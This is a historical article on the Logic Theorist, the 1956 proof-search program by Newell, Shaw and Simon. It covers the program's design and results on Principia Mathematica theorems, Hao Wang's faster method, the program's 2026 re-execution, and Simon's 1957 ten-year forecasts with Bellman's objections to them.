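# The Logic Theorist and Herbert Simon's Ten-Year Forecasts for Thinking Machines

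## How the Logic Theorist came to be built, 1955–1956

The Logic Theorist (LT) was a computer program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed it in late 1955, and it produced its first proof on a computer in August 1956. It went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Many histories call it the first artificial intelligence program. Its success emboldened Simon, who forecast in November 1957 that within ten years computers would hold the world chess title, prove an important new theorem and write admired music, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

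### A student of organisations and a radar station

Simon had trained as a political scientist, taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (Carnegie Tech, now Carnegie Mellon University), and studied how people make decisions. He told the interviewer Stewart (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, that at 19 he had studied how Milwaukee's city government chose between planting trees and hiring a recreation director. Real officials and managers lacked most of the facts and could not have calculated the best course even with them. They looked at a few options and took one that was good enough. Economists of the time instead assumed a decision maker who knew everything relevant and calculated the best course.

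This idea, which Simon called bounded rationality, later earned him a Nobel prize in economics. If people settle for "good enough", a theory of decisions has to describe how they search, including which options they look at, in what order, and when they stop. A list of instructions describes such a search better than equations do.

Newell's background was in physics and mathematics. At Stanford he took every class taught by George Pólya, a mathematician whose book *How to Solve It* (1945) set out rules of thumb for finding solutions. After an unhappy year of graduate mathematics at Princeton, Newell joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that did much of its work for the US Air Force. In a laboratory there, a small team built a full-scale mock-up of an air-defence early-warning station to study how crews decided what to do about radar sightings, and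 taped the crews' telephone calls. Simon was a consultant to the laboratory and met Newell early in 1952.

Newell worked on what the mock-up's radar screens would show with Shaw, a former actuary who had become a systems programmer at RAND. They used a punched-card calculator to work out the successive positions of imaginary aircraft and print them as maps. The marks on the paper stood for aeroplanes rather than quantities, and Simon told Stewart that this sounded a lot like thinking.

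In letters published in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Simon argued that only people who already thought of decision makers as information processors could have seen the computer as a model of a decision maker. Without the studies of organisations and of the radar station, he and Newell would have been "just as blind as the engineers and mathematicians". Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace the idea of searching by rules of thumb to Pólya on Newell's side and to bounded rationality on Simon's. The link to Pólya is less certain. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, point out that the early work on LT made no reference to Pólya, though they suspect, as Newell did, that his influence was real but implicit.

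A talk at RAND in the autumn of 1954 turned the interest into a project. Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described a running program that learned to recognise letters and other patterns. Simon's *Allen Newell* (1997) dates the talk to September, while Laird and Rosenbloom date it to a Friday in mid-November. Newell later described the talk as a conversion experience. Within months he had sketched a chess program, and in the first half of 1955 he moved to Pittsburgh to work with Simon, still on RAND's payroll. Shaw stayed in Santa Monica with the computer, and the three worked together by telephone, teletype and travel.

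Chess required more memory than the computers of the day had. In October 1955 they tried geometry instead, but a geometry program would have had to handle diagrams, so they soon switched to logic, which doesn't use them. They took their theorems from *Principia Mathematica* because, Simon told Stewart, it happened to be on his shelf.

### Proofs, algorithms and heuristics

In *Principia*, published between 1910 and 1913, Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms without relying on intuition at any step. Chapter 2 covers propositional logic, the logic of whole statements combined using "not", "or" and "implies". A formal proof in this system is a sequence of expressions, each of which must be an axiom, an earlier theorem, or something that a fixed rule produces from what came before.

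The chapter's first theorem, number 2.01, is short enough to follow. In words, if a statement implies its own negation, then the statement is false:

(p implies not-p) implies not-p.

One axiom is "(p or p) implies p". The rules allow any expression to replace p, and replacing p with not-p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* also defines "p implies q" as shorthand for "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p". This gives the theorem "(p implies not-p) implies not-p".

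Checking such a proof is clerical work, but finding it is harder because someone who starts with only the theorem has to choose the right axiom and the right substitution, and the number of possible chains grows very rapidly with their length. Newell, Shaw and Simon distinguished between algorithms and heuristics for this kind of search. They used "algorithm" to mean a procedure guaranteed to find a solution if one exists, however much work it takes, though programmers now use the word more loosely. A heuristic may find a solution, often with little work, but it isn't guaranteed to find one.

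Their example was a combination safe. Trying every combination in turn is an algorithm, because it must eventually open the door. If the safe has ten dials with a hundred positions each, there are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and a burglar testing a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. But if the lock is worn and clicks faintly when a dial reaches its correct position, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs to try at most a thousand positions. Listening for clicks is a heuristic, because it would fail on a well-made safe. LT's designers wanted clues like these clicks for finding proofs in logic.

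### From index cards to a RAND report

On 15 December 1955 Simon worked through the design by hand and showed that it was feasible. Edward Feigenbaum, then an undergraduate in one of Simon's graduate classes, recalled that Simon walked in after the vacation and announced, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine," to blank looks from the class.

One evening that January, before the program ran on any machine, Simon gathered his wife, their three children (aged nine, eleven and thirteen) and some graduate students in a Carnegie Tech building to act it out. In a passage of his autobiography reproduced in *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Simon explains that he and Newell had written each component of the program in English on an index card, with further cards for the contents of its memory, such as the axioms. Each person got a card and either carried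 out one routine or supplied one piece of memory, acting only when the routine a level above called on them. Together they proved the theorems Simon gave them. He compared them to the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, whom Socrates steers through geometry the boy has never learned.

The evening was good evidence that the method could find proofs, but weaker evidence that the instructions were complete, because people quietly repair instructions that make no sense. By May 1956 Newell and Simon were describing the program as "completely specified". In June they issued a full account, *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956), as a RAND report, which they revised in July. They wrote the program in what they called the Logic Language, for an imaginary computer, and said in the abstract that they were concerned with specifying the system, not with realising it in a computer.

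Seventy years later David Moews got that listing to run, probably the first time a computer rather than people had run it. Moews and Shrager (2026) describe the repairs in *Executable Archaeology*. Newell and Simon had used some operations without defining them. One routine looped forever because it tried to replace a variable with an expression containing that variable. A graduate student carrying out the routine from a card would presumably have noticed and stopped. The program also could not print a proof, only report that it had found one.

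### What Newell and Simon brought to Dartmouth

The computer scientist John McCarthy, with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, had meanwhile organised a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In their proposal, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) called its subject "artificial intelligence", a name McCarthy chose. Historians often treat the meeting as the start of the field, and a common account is that Newell and Simon arrived with a working program. Popular Science described LT as the one operational program presented there, stored on punch cards. History of Information, a reference site, says the pair demonstrated it. Shrager (March 2026), in an earlier paper also titled *Executable Archaeology*, gave two conflicting accounts. He wrote in the introduction that they brought "a system that actually ran", but a page later that the program was not yet running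 on any machine and they had only simulated it by hand.

The dates support the second version. Grace Solomonoff reconstructed the meeting from participants' notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, and found that it ran from about 18 June to 17 August. In late May McCarthy told the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded it, to expect Newell and Simon for the first two weeks. LT produced its first proof on a computer on 9 August, more than five weeks after that fortnight ended.

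Newell and Simon may not have kept to the plan. Ray Solomonoff's list of those who came includes both men but doesn't say which days they attended. Trenchard More, who attended for three weeks, remembered following them up a staircase to afternoon tea, but neither is in the attendance he took for the fifth and sixth weeks. Simon remembered the group discussing a paper by Ray Solomonoff, and the surviving version is dated 14 August. Newell and Simon may therefore have come later than planned or made a second visit. But the dated session notes in the *Directory of Box A*, an index to Ray Solomonoff's Dartmouth papers, run from 23 July to 15 August and cover seven speakers, none of them Newell or Simon. The same box holds a copy of their report.

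They therefore almost certainly presented the report, a detailed specification backed by proofs that people had worked out by following it. In their November 2026 paper, Moews and Shrager dropped the claim that the system ran and now describe it as "not yet completely running on any machine", which allows that parts of it may have run. The main contrary testimony comes from McCarthy (1987), who recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that only the LT team and Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program at IBM, had results from computer programs. McCarthy was writing three decades later and warned that he had consulted no documents.

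The other participants were not greatly impressed. Minsky later explained his own "perhaps surprisingly casual acceptance" of the work by saying that he had sketched a similar search procedure for geometry and simulated it by hand in an hour or so. His reaction makes more sense if he was also shown a hand simulation. Ray Solomonoff described the whole summer as not "very suggestive". McCarthy did draw on Newell and Simon's programming language, though not on their theorem prover.

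The proof of 9 August was of theorem 2.01, the three-step example above, and came from JOHNNIAC, the computer that RAND had built in Santa Monica and named after the mathematician John von Neumann. In September the *IRE Transactions on Information Theory*, an engineering journal, published the report almost unchanged, so the first printed account of LT still described the version for the imaginary computer. On 2 October Simon posted a copy to Russell. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 3086* (2004) quotes a line of his reply, dated a month later, saying he was "quite willing to believe" that a machine could do everything in deductive logic.

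### IPL and Lisp

Turning the report's design into a program for JOHNNIAC required a new kind of programming language. Programmers in 1956 mostly wrote machine code, or a simple shorthand for it, and mostly for arithmetic. They could usually work out beforehand how much memory a calculation would need. Nobody could do this for LT, because it created new expressions to prove as it ran, and their number and length could not be known in advance.

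The answer was a series of languages called IPL, for Information Processing Language. The report's Logic Language was later called IPL-I, and IPL-II was the first to run on a computer. The languages were built around lists. Each cell in a list holds the address of an item and the address of the next cell, so the cells can be anywhere in memory, and inserting an item means changing an address or two instead of moving everything after it. On JOHNNIAC, both addresses fit in a single word of memory. From IPL-II on, a list could contain other lists, which suited logical expressions with brackets inside brackets. Routines could call themselves to process the inner lists, and the program could claim more memory while it was running.

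All this used a large share of a small machine's resources. IPL-III, which Newell thought the most beautiful of the series, used so much memory that the group soon gave it up. Writing programs in the IPLs was also laborious, since the languages looked like assembly code and programmers had to free every memory cell that was no longer needed.

McCarthy wanted to combine IPL's lists with the style of Fortran, IBM's new language for numerical work, in which a programmer writes something close to algebra. As a consultant to an IBM project on proving geometry theorems, he first proposed adding list processing to Fortran, but concluded that Fortran was inadequate for this. He began Lisp in the autumn of 1958. Lisp had a much cleaner notation than IPL and a "garbage collector", which recovers unused memory automatically. Shrager, who spent months writing a modern interpreter for IPL-V, judged that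 IPL already had nearly everything else that Lisp had. Lisp soon became the standard language of AI research, and IPL had all but died out by the early 1970s.

### Was it the first AI program?

By date alone, the Logic Theorist (LT) was not the first artificial intelligence program. Cordeschi (2007), in *AI Turns Fifty*, lists several earlier candidates. In 1952 Anthony Oettinger in Cambridge described a program that imitated a child sent out shopping. It searched shops at random for an article, remembered which shop stocked what, and went straight to the right shop the next time. Christopher Strachey published a report on a checkers program the same year. Samuel had a checkers program running on an IBM computer in 1952 and, by Cordeschi's account, a version that learned from experience in 1954, a year before LT was designed.

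Samuel's checkers program is the serious rival to LT, since it also searched by heuristics. Shrager prefers LT because Samuel set out to build a checkers player, while Newell, Shaw and Simon set out to model human thought across many kinds of task. This is a fair account of LT but is less fair to Samuel. Ray Solomonoff heard Samuel speak at Dartmouth on 6 August and noted that he was "entirely interested in the learning problem, not so much in checkers".

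The remaining difference between Samuel's program and LT is their purpose. Samuel wanted a machine that learned, by whatever means worked. Newell, Shaw and Simon meant their program as a theory of how people solve problems, to be tested against what people do. Simon thought LT became so influential, when others were working along similar lines, because it had this wider aim and because it actually ran. That gives LT a good claim to a narrower title than "first AI program". Shrager's wording has also become more cautious, from "widely regarded" as the first in March 2026 to "regarded by some" in November, when Shrager was writing with Moews.

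## How the Logic Theorist searched for proofs, and what it found

Newell, Shaw and Simon reported LT's first results at a computer conference in February 1957. Their paper, *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (1957), describes experiments in which they changed the program's parts and the list of theorems it could use, then measured how much work each proof took.

### The axioms and the British Museum algorithm

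LT started from *Principia*'s five axioms for propositional logic, which have these numbers in the book:

- 1.2: (p or p) implies p
- 1.3: q implies (p or q)
- 1.4: (p or q) implies (q or p)
- 1.5: (p or (q or r)) implies (q or (p or r))
- 1.6: (q implies r) implies ((p or q) implies (p or r))

Three rules produce new theorems from these. Substitution must change a variable everywhere it occurs. Replacement swaps "p implies q" for "not-p or q", or the other way round. Detachment makes B a theorem if both A and "A implies B" are theorems. The proof of theorem 2.01 used substitution and replacement.

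The crudest way to find a proof is to generate every possible proof, shortest first, until one proves the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually write every book in the museum. The algorithm applies the rules to the axioms in every way they allow, removes duplicates, and repeats the process with the results added to the axioms. It will reach any theorem that has a proof, but it generates the same expressions in the same order whatever the theorem is. They estimated that it would need hundreds of thousands of years to prove the theorems in chapter 2.

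### Working backwards from the theorem

LT began with the theorem to be proved and worked back towards axioms and theorems already on its list. One of its four methods, substitution, searched the list for an item that would become the target expression once the item's variables were filled in. If it found one, the proof was complete.

Each of the other methods replaced the problem with a subproblem. To prove B by detachment, LT looked for a theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. To prove an expression of the form "A implies C", LT could use either of two chaining methods. In forward chaining, it looked for a theorem "A implies B", which left "B implies C" to prove. In backward chaining, it looked for a theorem "B implies C", which left "A implies B" to prove.

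All four methods needed a way to choose substitutions, since a variable can stand for infinitely many expressions. LT used a routine called matching, which compared two expressions part by part and let the differences determine the substitutions. Theorem 2.02 is a simple case:

q implies (p implies q).

The Logic Theorist (LT) can prove "q implies (p implies q)" by matching it against axiom 1.3, "B implies (A or B)", written here with capitals to keep the variables apart. The main connective in both is "implies". On the left, q must match B, so LT replaces B with q throughout the axiom, giving "q implies (A or q)". On the right, "p implies q" must then match "A or q". The connectives differ, but "p implies q" means "not-p or q", so replacing A with not-p makes the two match. LT proved the theorem in about 10 seconds, compared with 158 seconds for exhaustive generation.

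Theorem 2.45 needs a subproblem:

not-(p or q) implies not-p.

No theorem on the list becomes this expression by substitution alone. But theorem 2.16 is "(A implies B) implies (not-B implies not-A)", and its right side matches the expression if p replaces A and "p or q" replaces B. Detachment then leaves the left side to prove, "p implies (p or q)", which is theorem 2.2 and already on the list. The proof is two steps long, but LT took about 12 minutes to find it because it first tried many candidates that failed.

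An executive routine controlled the order of the search. It tried substitution on the original theorem first. If this failed, it searched the theorem list for detachments and tried substitution on each subproblem as soon as it had created it. If substitution failed, the subproblem went on a waiting list. The routine then did the same with forward chaining and backward chaining. After that, it took the next subproblem from the waiting list and repeated the process. One successful substitution completed the proof, because proving any subproblem also proved the original theorem. Otherwise, LT stopped when it ran out of time, memory or subproblems.

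To save effort, LT also ran a similarity test before trying to match two expressions. For each side of an expression, it counted the levels of nesting, the distinct variables, and the places that variables occupied. If the two expressions' counts differed, LT skipped the match. For example, axiom 1.2 has two variable places on its left side and theorem 2.02 has only one, so LT could reject the axiom without trying to match it.

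The test sometimes rejects a theorem that would have worked. Axiom 1.3 proves "(p or r) implies (q or (p or r))" by a single substitution, but the test rejects it because the counts differ. The test also saved little effort overall, because running it took time and matching a bad candidate often fails at the first or second comparison anyway.

### Thirty-eight of fifty-two

For the main trial, LT attempted the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 in order. Before each attempt, Newell, Shaw and Simon gave it all the earlier theorems, whether or not it had proved them. LT proved 38 theorems. Of these proofs, 17 took one step, 19 took two and 2 took three. About half took less than a minute each, though a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

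Proving 38 of the 52 theorems is a weaker result than it sounds, because LT could use earlier theorems in the chapter as well as the axioms, including theorems it had failed to prove. Seventeen of the 38 were axioms or earlier theorems with the variables filled in, and most of the rest needed one subproblem. By the last theorem, LT had 56 axioms and theorems to choose from, many of them closely related to the one it had to prove.

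Longer proofs were hard because the subproblems multiplied. LT had three methods for turning one subproblem into several more, and each method could use any suitable theorem on the list. If each subproblem produced ten more, there would be a hundred after two rounds and a thousand after three. In most of its 14 failures, LT ran out of time or memory.

Theorem 2.31, on which LT reported failure after 23 minutes, shows how little extra depth it took:

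(p or (q or r)) implies ((p or q) or r).

In principle, LT's methods can prove this in four steps, one more than the longest proofs LT found, assuming the similarity test doesn't reject any step. Backward chaining from axiom 1.4 changes the right side to "r or (p or q)", and backward chaining from axiom 1.5 changes that to "p or (r or q)". Detachment from axiom 1.6 then removes the "p or" from both sides, leaving "(q or r) implies (r or q)", which is axiom 1.4.

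LT could not have proved theorem 2.13, "p or not-not-not-p", even with more time. The natural proof starts from theorem 2.11, "p or not-p", and uses axiom 1.6 to change not-p to not-not-not-p. The theorem resembles only the "(p or r)" at the end of the axiom, inside a second implication. LT's detachment method compared a problem only with the whole right side of a theorem, so it missed the resemblance.

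A longer theorem list could also increase LT's work. LT proved theorem 2.48, "not-(p or q) implies (p or not-q)", with less work when it had fewer theorems to choose from. The proof needs only axiom 1.3 and theorem 2.46, "not-(p or q) implies not-q", and backward chaining can join the two. LT had to compare every other theorem on the list with each problem, and each irrelevant match created another subproblem. Adding theorems therefore helped LT only when the new ones shortened a proof enough to outweigh the extra searching.

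### Theorem 2.85 and Bertrand Russell

The best-known result attributed to LT is a proof simpler than the one in *Principia*. Simon told Russell about it in a letter of 9 September 1957, nearly a year after sending him the first report on the program. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 80426* (2011) shows that he enclosed *Empirical Explorations* and a companion paper on programming LT. In an extract on the Portal Site for Russellian in Japan, Simon wrote that the machine had "created a beautifully simple proof to replace a far more complex one" in under five minutes, and that he was not sure schoolboys should hear of it.

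Russell replied on 21 September that he was delighted by "the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me". He agreed about the schoolboys, and asked how anyone could expect them to learn sums once they knew machines did them better.

Many accounts give a different line as Russell's response to the more elegant proof. *Principia Mathematica*, a 2010 post on the blog Man Without Qualities that cites Hunter Crowther-Heyck's biography of Simon, says Russell wished he had known before he and Whitehead "wasted ten years doing it by hand". But the sentence before this wish, about his delight that a machine could now do *Principia*, comes from his answer to the first letter, according to *Problem-Solving*, Lewis's review of Simon's autobiography. Russell wrote that answer in November 1956, ten months before Simon's letter about the simpler proof. Lewis also finds a "sardonic touch" in both replies,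 which Simon apparently missed. That may be right about the first reply, but in the second Russell was answering a letter that was itself half joking.

The published extract doesn't name the theorem, and *Empirical Explorations* doesn't report the proof. Later accounts identify the theorem as 2.85. Shrager places the proof among the runs that produced the 38 proofs, but 2.85 is close to the end of the chapter, well past the 52 theorems in that trial. If the theorem was 2.85, LT must have found the proof in a separate run.

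The theorem is:

((p or q) implies (p or r)) implies (p or (q implies r)).

The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt discussed the theorem on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. In *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, Pratt (2011) points out that the theorem is easily seen to be true. If p is true, the right side is true, and if p is false, both sides reduce to "q implies r". Whitehead and Russell, who had to work from their axioms, took six steps and used three earlier theorems. Pratt asked whether anyone knew LT's argument.

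LT's methods can certainly produce a shorter proof, though it may not be the one LT found. The right side of the theorem means "p or (not-q or r)". Backward chaining from axiom 1.5 turns this into "not-q or (p or r)", which is the same as "q implies (p or r)". The subproblem is then:

((p or q) implies (p or r)) implies (q implies (p or r)).

Theorem 2.06 is "(A implies B) implies ((B implies C) implies (A implies C))". Its right side matches the subproblem if A is q, B is "p or q" and C is "p or r". Detachment then leaves "q implies (p or q)" to be proved, which is axiom 1.3. The proof takes three steps, the same number as the longest proofs in the main trial.

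Newell, Shaw and Simon submitted the new proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a student project at Swarthmore College, gives the usual story, that the three men had listed LT as a co-author and the journal would not publish a paper written partly by a machine. Pratt found the same explanation on a rare-book dealer's site, which quoted the Babbage Institute. Wikipedia instead said that the journal did not consider a new proof of an elementary theorem notable. It cited a book by Daniel Crevier, but Pratt could not find the statement there.

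Neither version comes from the editor. The second is at least a reason a logic journal might have had whoever wrote the paper, and Pratt thought such a simple theorem would interest psychologists more than logicians. In September 1957 the journal also printed a review in which the logician Andrzej Ehrenfeucht objected to the 1956 paper's lack of precise definitions and called the result a kind of "hieroglyphic writing".

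### Hao Wang's faster method

The logician Hao Wang had a more damaging objection. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a program for an IBM 704 computer that proved every theorem in the first five chapters of *Principia*, more than 200 in all, in about 37 minutes. The proving took less than three minutes, and the rest of the time went on reading in the theorems and printing the proofs. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), Wang reported that the program proved the 52 theorems from LT's trial in less than five minutes, or under half a minute without input and output. It proved theorem 2.45 in about 3 seconds, compared with LT's 12 minutes, and theorem 2.31, which LT had failed to prove, in about 6 seconds.

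The IBM 704 and JOHNNIAC were different machines, so the times don't compare the methods exactly. But Wang's method also avoided the search that had cost LT so much. It writes a theorem as two lists with an arrow between them, meaning that if everything on the left is true, then something on the right is true. It then finds the first connective and removes it by a fixed rule. For theorem 2.45 this gives:

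1. not-(P or Q) → not-P
2. → not-P, P or Q
3. P → P or Q
4. P → P, Q

In the second line, "P or Q" moves to the right of the arrow and loses its "not". In the third, P moves to the left and loses its "not" too. The last line has no connectives, and P appears on both sides, so it must be true. Some rules split a line in two, and then both resulting lines have to pass. Each rule removes a connective, so the process always ends, and if any final line fails, the original expression is not a theorem. LT could fail to find a proof, but it could never establish that an expression was not a theorem.

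Newell, Shaw and Simon considered systematic methods but rejected truth tables, which check every combination of true and false, because these do not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. They estimated that a systematic search for such proofs would take thousands of years on theorem 2.45. Wang compared using LT to taking a butcher's knife to a chicken, and wrote that its designers had "failed even to kill the chicken". In reply to their estimate, he said that they had chosen "a particularly inefficient algorithm" and that it was hard to see why his own proofs were less acceptable.

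Wang expected the objection that the comparison was unfair because the approaches were so different, and Pratt makes a version of it. Wang wanted an efficient way to find proofs and was free to choose the rules. Newell and Simon wanted to know how a person might solve the problems Whitehead and Russell had set themselves, so they had to keep *Principia*'s axioms. The abstract of their 1956 report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, supports this by describing LT's methods as similar to those observed in human problem solving.

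This is a good defence of LT's purpose, but it doesn't justify the comparison with the British Museum algorithm. Beating that algorithm showed that LT's heuristics were better than blind generation, but not that heuristics were better than algorithms in general. Wang showed that for propositional logic they were not. The defence also makes LT's success depend on whether people solve such problems the way LT did. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon could compare only broad features of the program's behaviour with people's, because psychologists had not collected more detailed data.

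Wang did not think efficient algorithms would always be available. He accepted that harder areas such as number theory might need partial strategies, and wanted to save the argument for those cases. In *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, O'Leary (1991) describes LT and Wang's program as the first two major published works in automated theorem proving. Martin Davis had written a program in 1954 for theorems about addition, but did not publish the results.

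### Running the program again

In 2026, Moews got the 1956 specification to run, using an interpreter he wrote in Python. The specification is only a little over 400 lines long, because Newell and Simon could leave many details to the people who acted it out. Shrager ran a later version of nearly 3,000 lines the same year.

Shrager's version comes from Einar Stefferud's 1963 RAND report, which presented LT as a teaching example in IPL-V, the first widely available version of IPL. The hardest errors appeared after the program had stopped crashing on Shrager's new interpreter. It produced thousands of lines of plausible output but failed to prove easy theorems. LT normally tries many steps that lead nowhere, so it was difficult to tell a mistake in the code from an unlucky guess. Shaw had described the same problem with the original program.

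Two AI systems, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, eventually traced the faults to Shrager's interpreter. The last fault was in a routine for copying lists. Claude compared the routine with the code on a set of punched cards from 1962, and a one-line correction made LT work.

The program then proved 16 of 23 theorems: 13 of 16 from chapter 2, and 3 of 7 from chapters 3 and 4. The conditions differed from those of 1957. LT began with only the axioms and some definitions, and could use an earlier theorem only if it had proved it. For example, its proof of theorem 4.25, that p is equivalent to "p or p", used theorem 2.2, which it had proved earlier in the run. Shrager also limited each theorem to 20,000 interpreter steps, although LT could finish a search already in progress. The whole run took a few seconds on a laptop and would probably have taken JOHNNIAC hours.

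Shrager calls the results consistent with the original program's known behaviour, but the 2026 run proved theorem 2.13, which was beyond the methods of 1957. The two proofs printed in Shrager's paper are of other theorems, so it is unclear how the program proved this one. Stefferud had added a method for replacing parts of an expression, and the natural proof of 2.13 replaces not-p with not-not-not-p. But Shrager describes the method as exchanging a part for something known to be equivalent, and none of the definitions supplied to LT makes those two expressions equivalent. The new method may have proved 2.13 by a less direct route, or one of Stefferud's many smaller changes may have been responsible.

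Some of the failures are odd too. For example, LT did not prove theorem 2.21, "not-p implies (p implies q)", although it had just proved theorem 2.2, "p implies (p or q)". Substituting not-p for p in theorem 2.2 and applying the definition of "implies" gives 2.21 immediately.

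## The four forecasts of 1957 and the objections to them

Simon made his forecasts on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, fifteen months after LT's first proof on a computer. The society's members used mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* early the next year. They had worked out its content together, and excused the arrangement with the verse from Genesis in which Jacob passes himself off as Esau.

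### Problems that operations research could not solve

Part of the talk was a history of the computer, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had to produce logarithm tables so large that he could not expect to live to finish them, even with three or four skilled helpers. In a bookshop he opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* to the passage on pin-making, where each worker performs one small step, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. He had two workshops do the same calculations separately to check each other. Charles Babbage then saw that a machine could take over the clerical work. Simon, a political scientist among mathematicians, joked that the real inventor of the computer was therefore an economist. His own family had divided the work in much the same way when they acted out LT from index cards.

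Simon then divided problems into two kinds. A well-structured problem is one that people can state explicitly in numbers and solve with known, feasible calculations. Any other problem is ill-structured, and Simon gave three reasons why. Its main elements may be words or symbols, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Its goal may be vague; for example, there is no agreed measure of how good a school system is. Or there may be no usable algorithm, which he thought was true of most practical problems.

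Most of an executive's important decisions were ill-structured, so operations research had done more for the production-scheduling clerk than for the vice-president. Simon told his audience that this was about to change, because researchers were learning how people solve ill-structured problems with heuristics and how to program computers to do the same.

LT was weaker support for this than it seemed. It worked on symbols rather than numbers, and its designers knew of no algorithm they thought practical. But its goal was exact, because a sequence of expressions either is a proof or isn't, so LT offered no evidence about problems with vague goals, including many that vice-presidents faced. The following summer, Wang's program showed that there was also a fast algorithm for LT's theorems.

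### The forecasts and their evidence

Simon gave all four forecasts the same limit of ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form either of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

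The exact wording of the forecasts affects how they should be judged. The first makes an exception only if chess officials bar the computer from competing. The second requires the computer to find the theorem as well as prove it, so proving a mathematician's existing conjecture would not be enough. The shorter proof that Simon had described to Russell two months earlier would not count either, because the theorem was old. The third depends on what critics think, and the fourth on what most psychologists do. A 2020 Conversable Economist post that quotes the talk at length ends the fourth forecast at "qualitative statements". This shortened version would be almost certain to come true, since any theory put into words is a qualitative statement. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording.

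Simon based the forecasts on a few existing programs and on how fast the research was moving. He said that LT, the program most fully reported in print, did the "creative" and "intuitive" work of finding proofs rather than the routine work of checking them. He added that it was also being used to predict how people behave when they solve such problems. Selfridge and a colleague, G. P. Dinneen, had written a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several others knew the rudiments of chess. Another designed small standard electric motors for a manufacturer from the customer's specifications. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, which Simon believed was in the counterpoint of the Renaissance composer Palestrina, and "a competent judge" had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting.

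Simon warned the audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few" and that he could not give the detailed evidence there. The music forecast was closest to its evidence, since it needed several critics to say something a little stronger than one judge had already said. The chess forecast was much further from its evidence, because playing rudimentary chess is a long way from winning the world title.

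LT's own results gave reason to doubt the mathematics forecast. None of its proofs in the main trial had gone beyond three steps, because subproblems multiplied so quickly. If each subproblem produced ten more, a computer a thousand times faster would search only three steps deeper. A program looking for an important theorem would presumably also have to know a lot of mathematics, but irrelevant theorems had slowed LT down. Faster machines alone would therefore not have been enough. The forecast also required much better heuristics within ten years, and nobody could tell from fifteen months of running LT how quickly those would come.

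Simon also made a broader claim without giving a date. He said that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

### Bellman's letter

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, where Shaw worked and Newell still held a post, published the first objection. Bellman had introduced dynamic programming, a way of solving a large problem by first solving the smaller ones inside it. Bellman (1958) opened his letter to the editor of *Operations Research* by advising anyone who wanted to be a prophet with honour in his own time and country to follow the Principle of Optimism, "Never make negative predictions."

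In their reply, also printed as a *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell took Bellman to be charging that the forecasts were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Nobody could settle in 1958 whether the forecasts were correct. But they had a deadline and fairly clear conditions, so anyone could check them in 1967, unlike the claim about "a visible future".

Bellman objected to what he saw as mysticism in applying mental words to machines, and thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create "without a careful statement as to what is meant by these terms". Simon and Newell answered that they had given no special explanation because the terms meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans", as Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote them.

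This answer is clearer than it may look. If a student found a proof of theorem 2.45, nobody would hesitate to say that the student had been thinking, and LT found one too. But if behaviour is all that counts, Wang's program was also thinking, and much faster, although it only removed connectives by fixed rules. When they wrote for psychologists, Newell and Simon wanted more than right answers. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) asked that a theory predict how well a person performs a given task, explain which processes and mechanisms the person uses, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving. By that standard, a machine could match what people do without thinking the way they do, so Bellman had reason to ask which of the two Simon meant.

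As for sensationalism, Simon had told the banquet that it was not his aim "to surprise or shock you", and he had warned how few examples there were. But he gave that warning before the forecasts, and he delivered the line about machines that think straight after them, as the simplest way to summarise the situation. Anyone who remembered only the summary would have missed the warning.

### "Any work that a man can do"

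The talk ended with people's place in a world where machines surpass them intellectually. Simon returned to the subject in 1960, writing that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often quote this line as an example of early overconfidence. Luke Muehlhauser looked up the originals of many such forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research on AI risk. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he argues that in context it is less clear that Simon was forecasting machines with general human-level intelligence.

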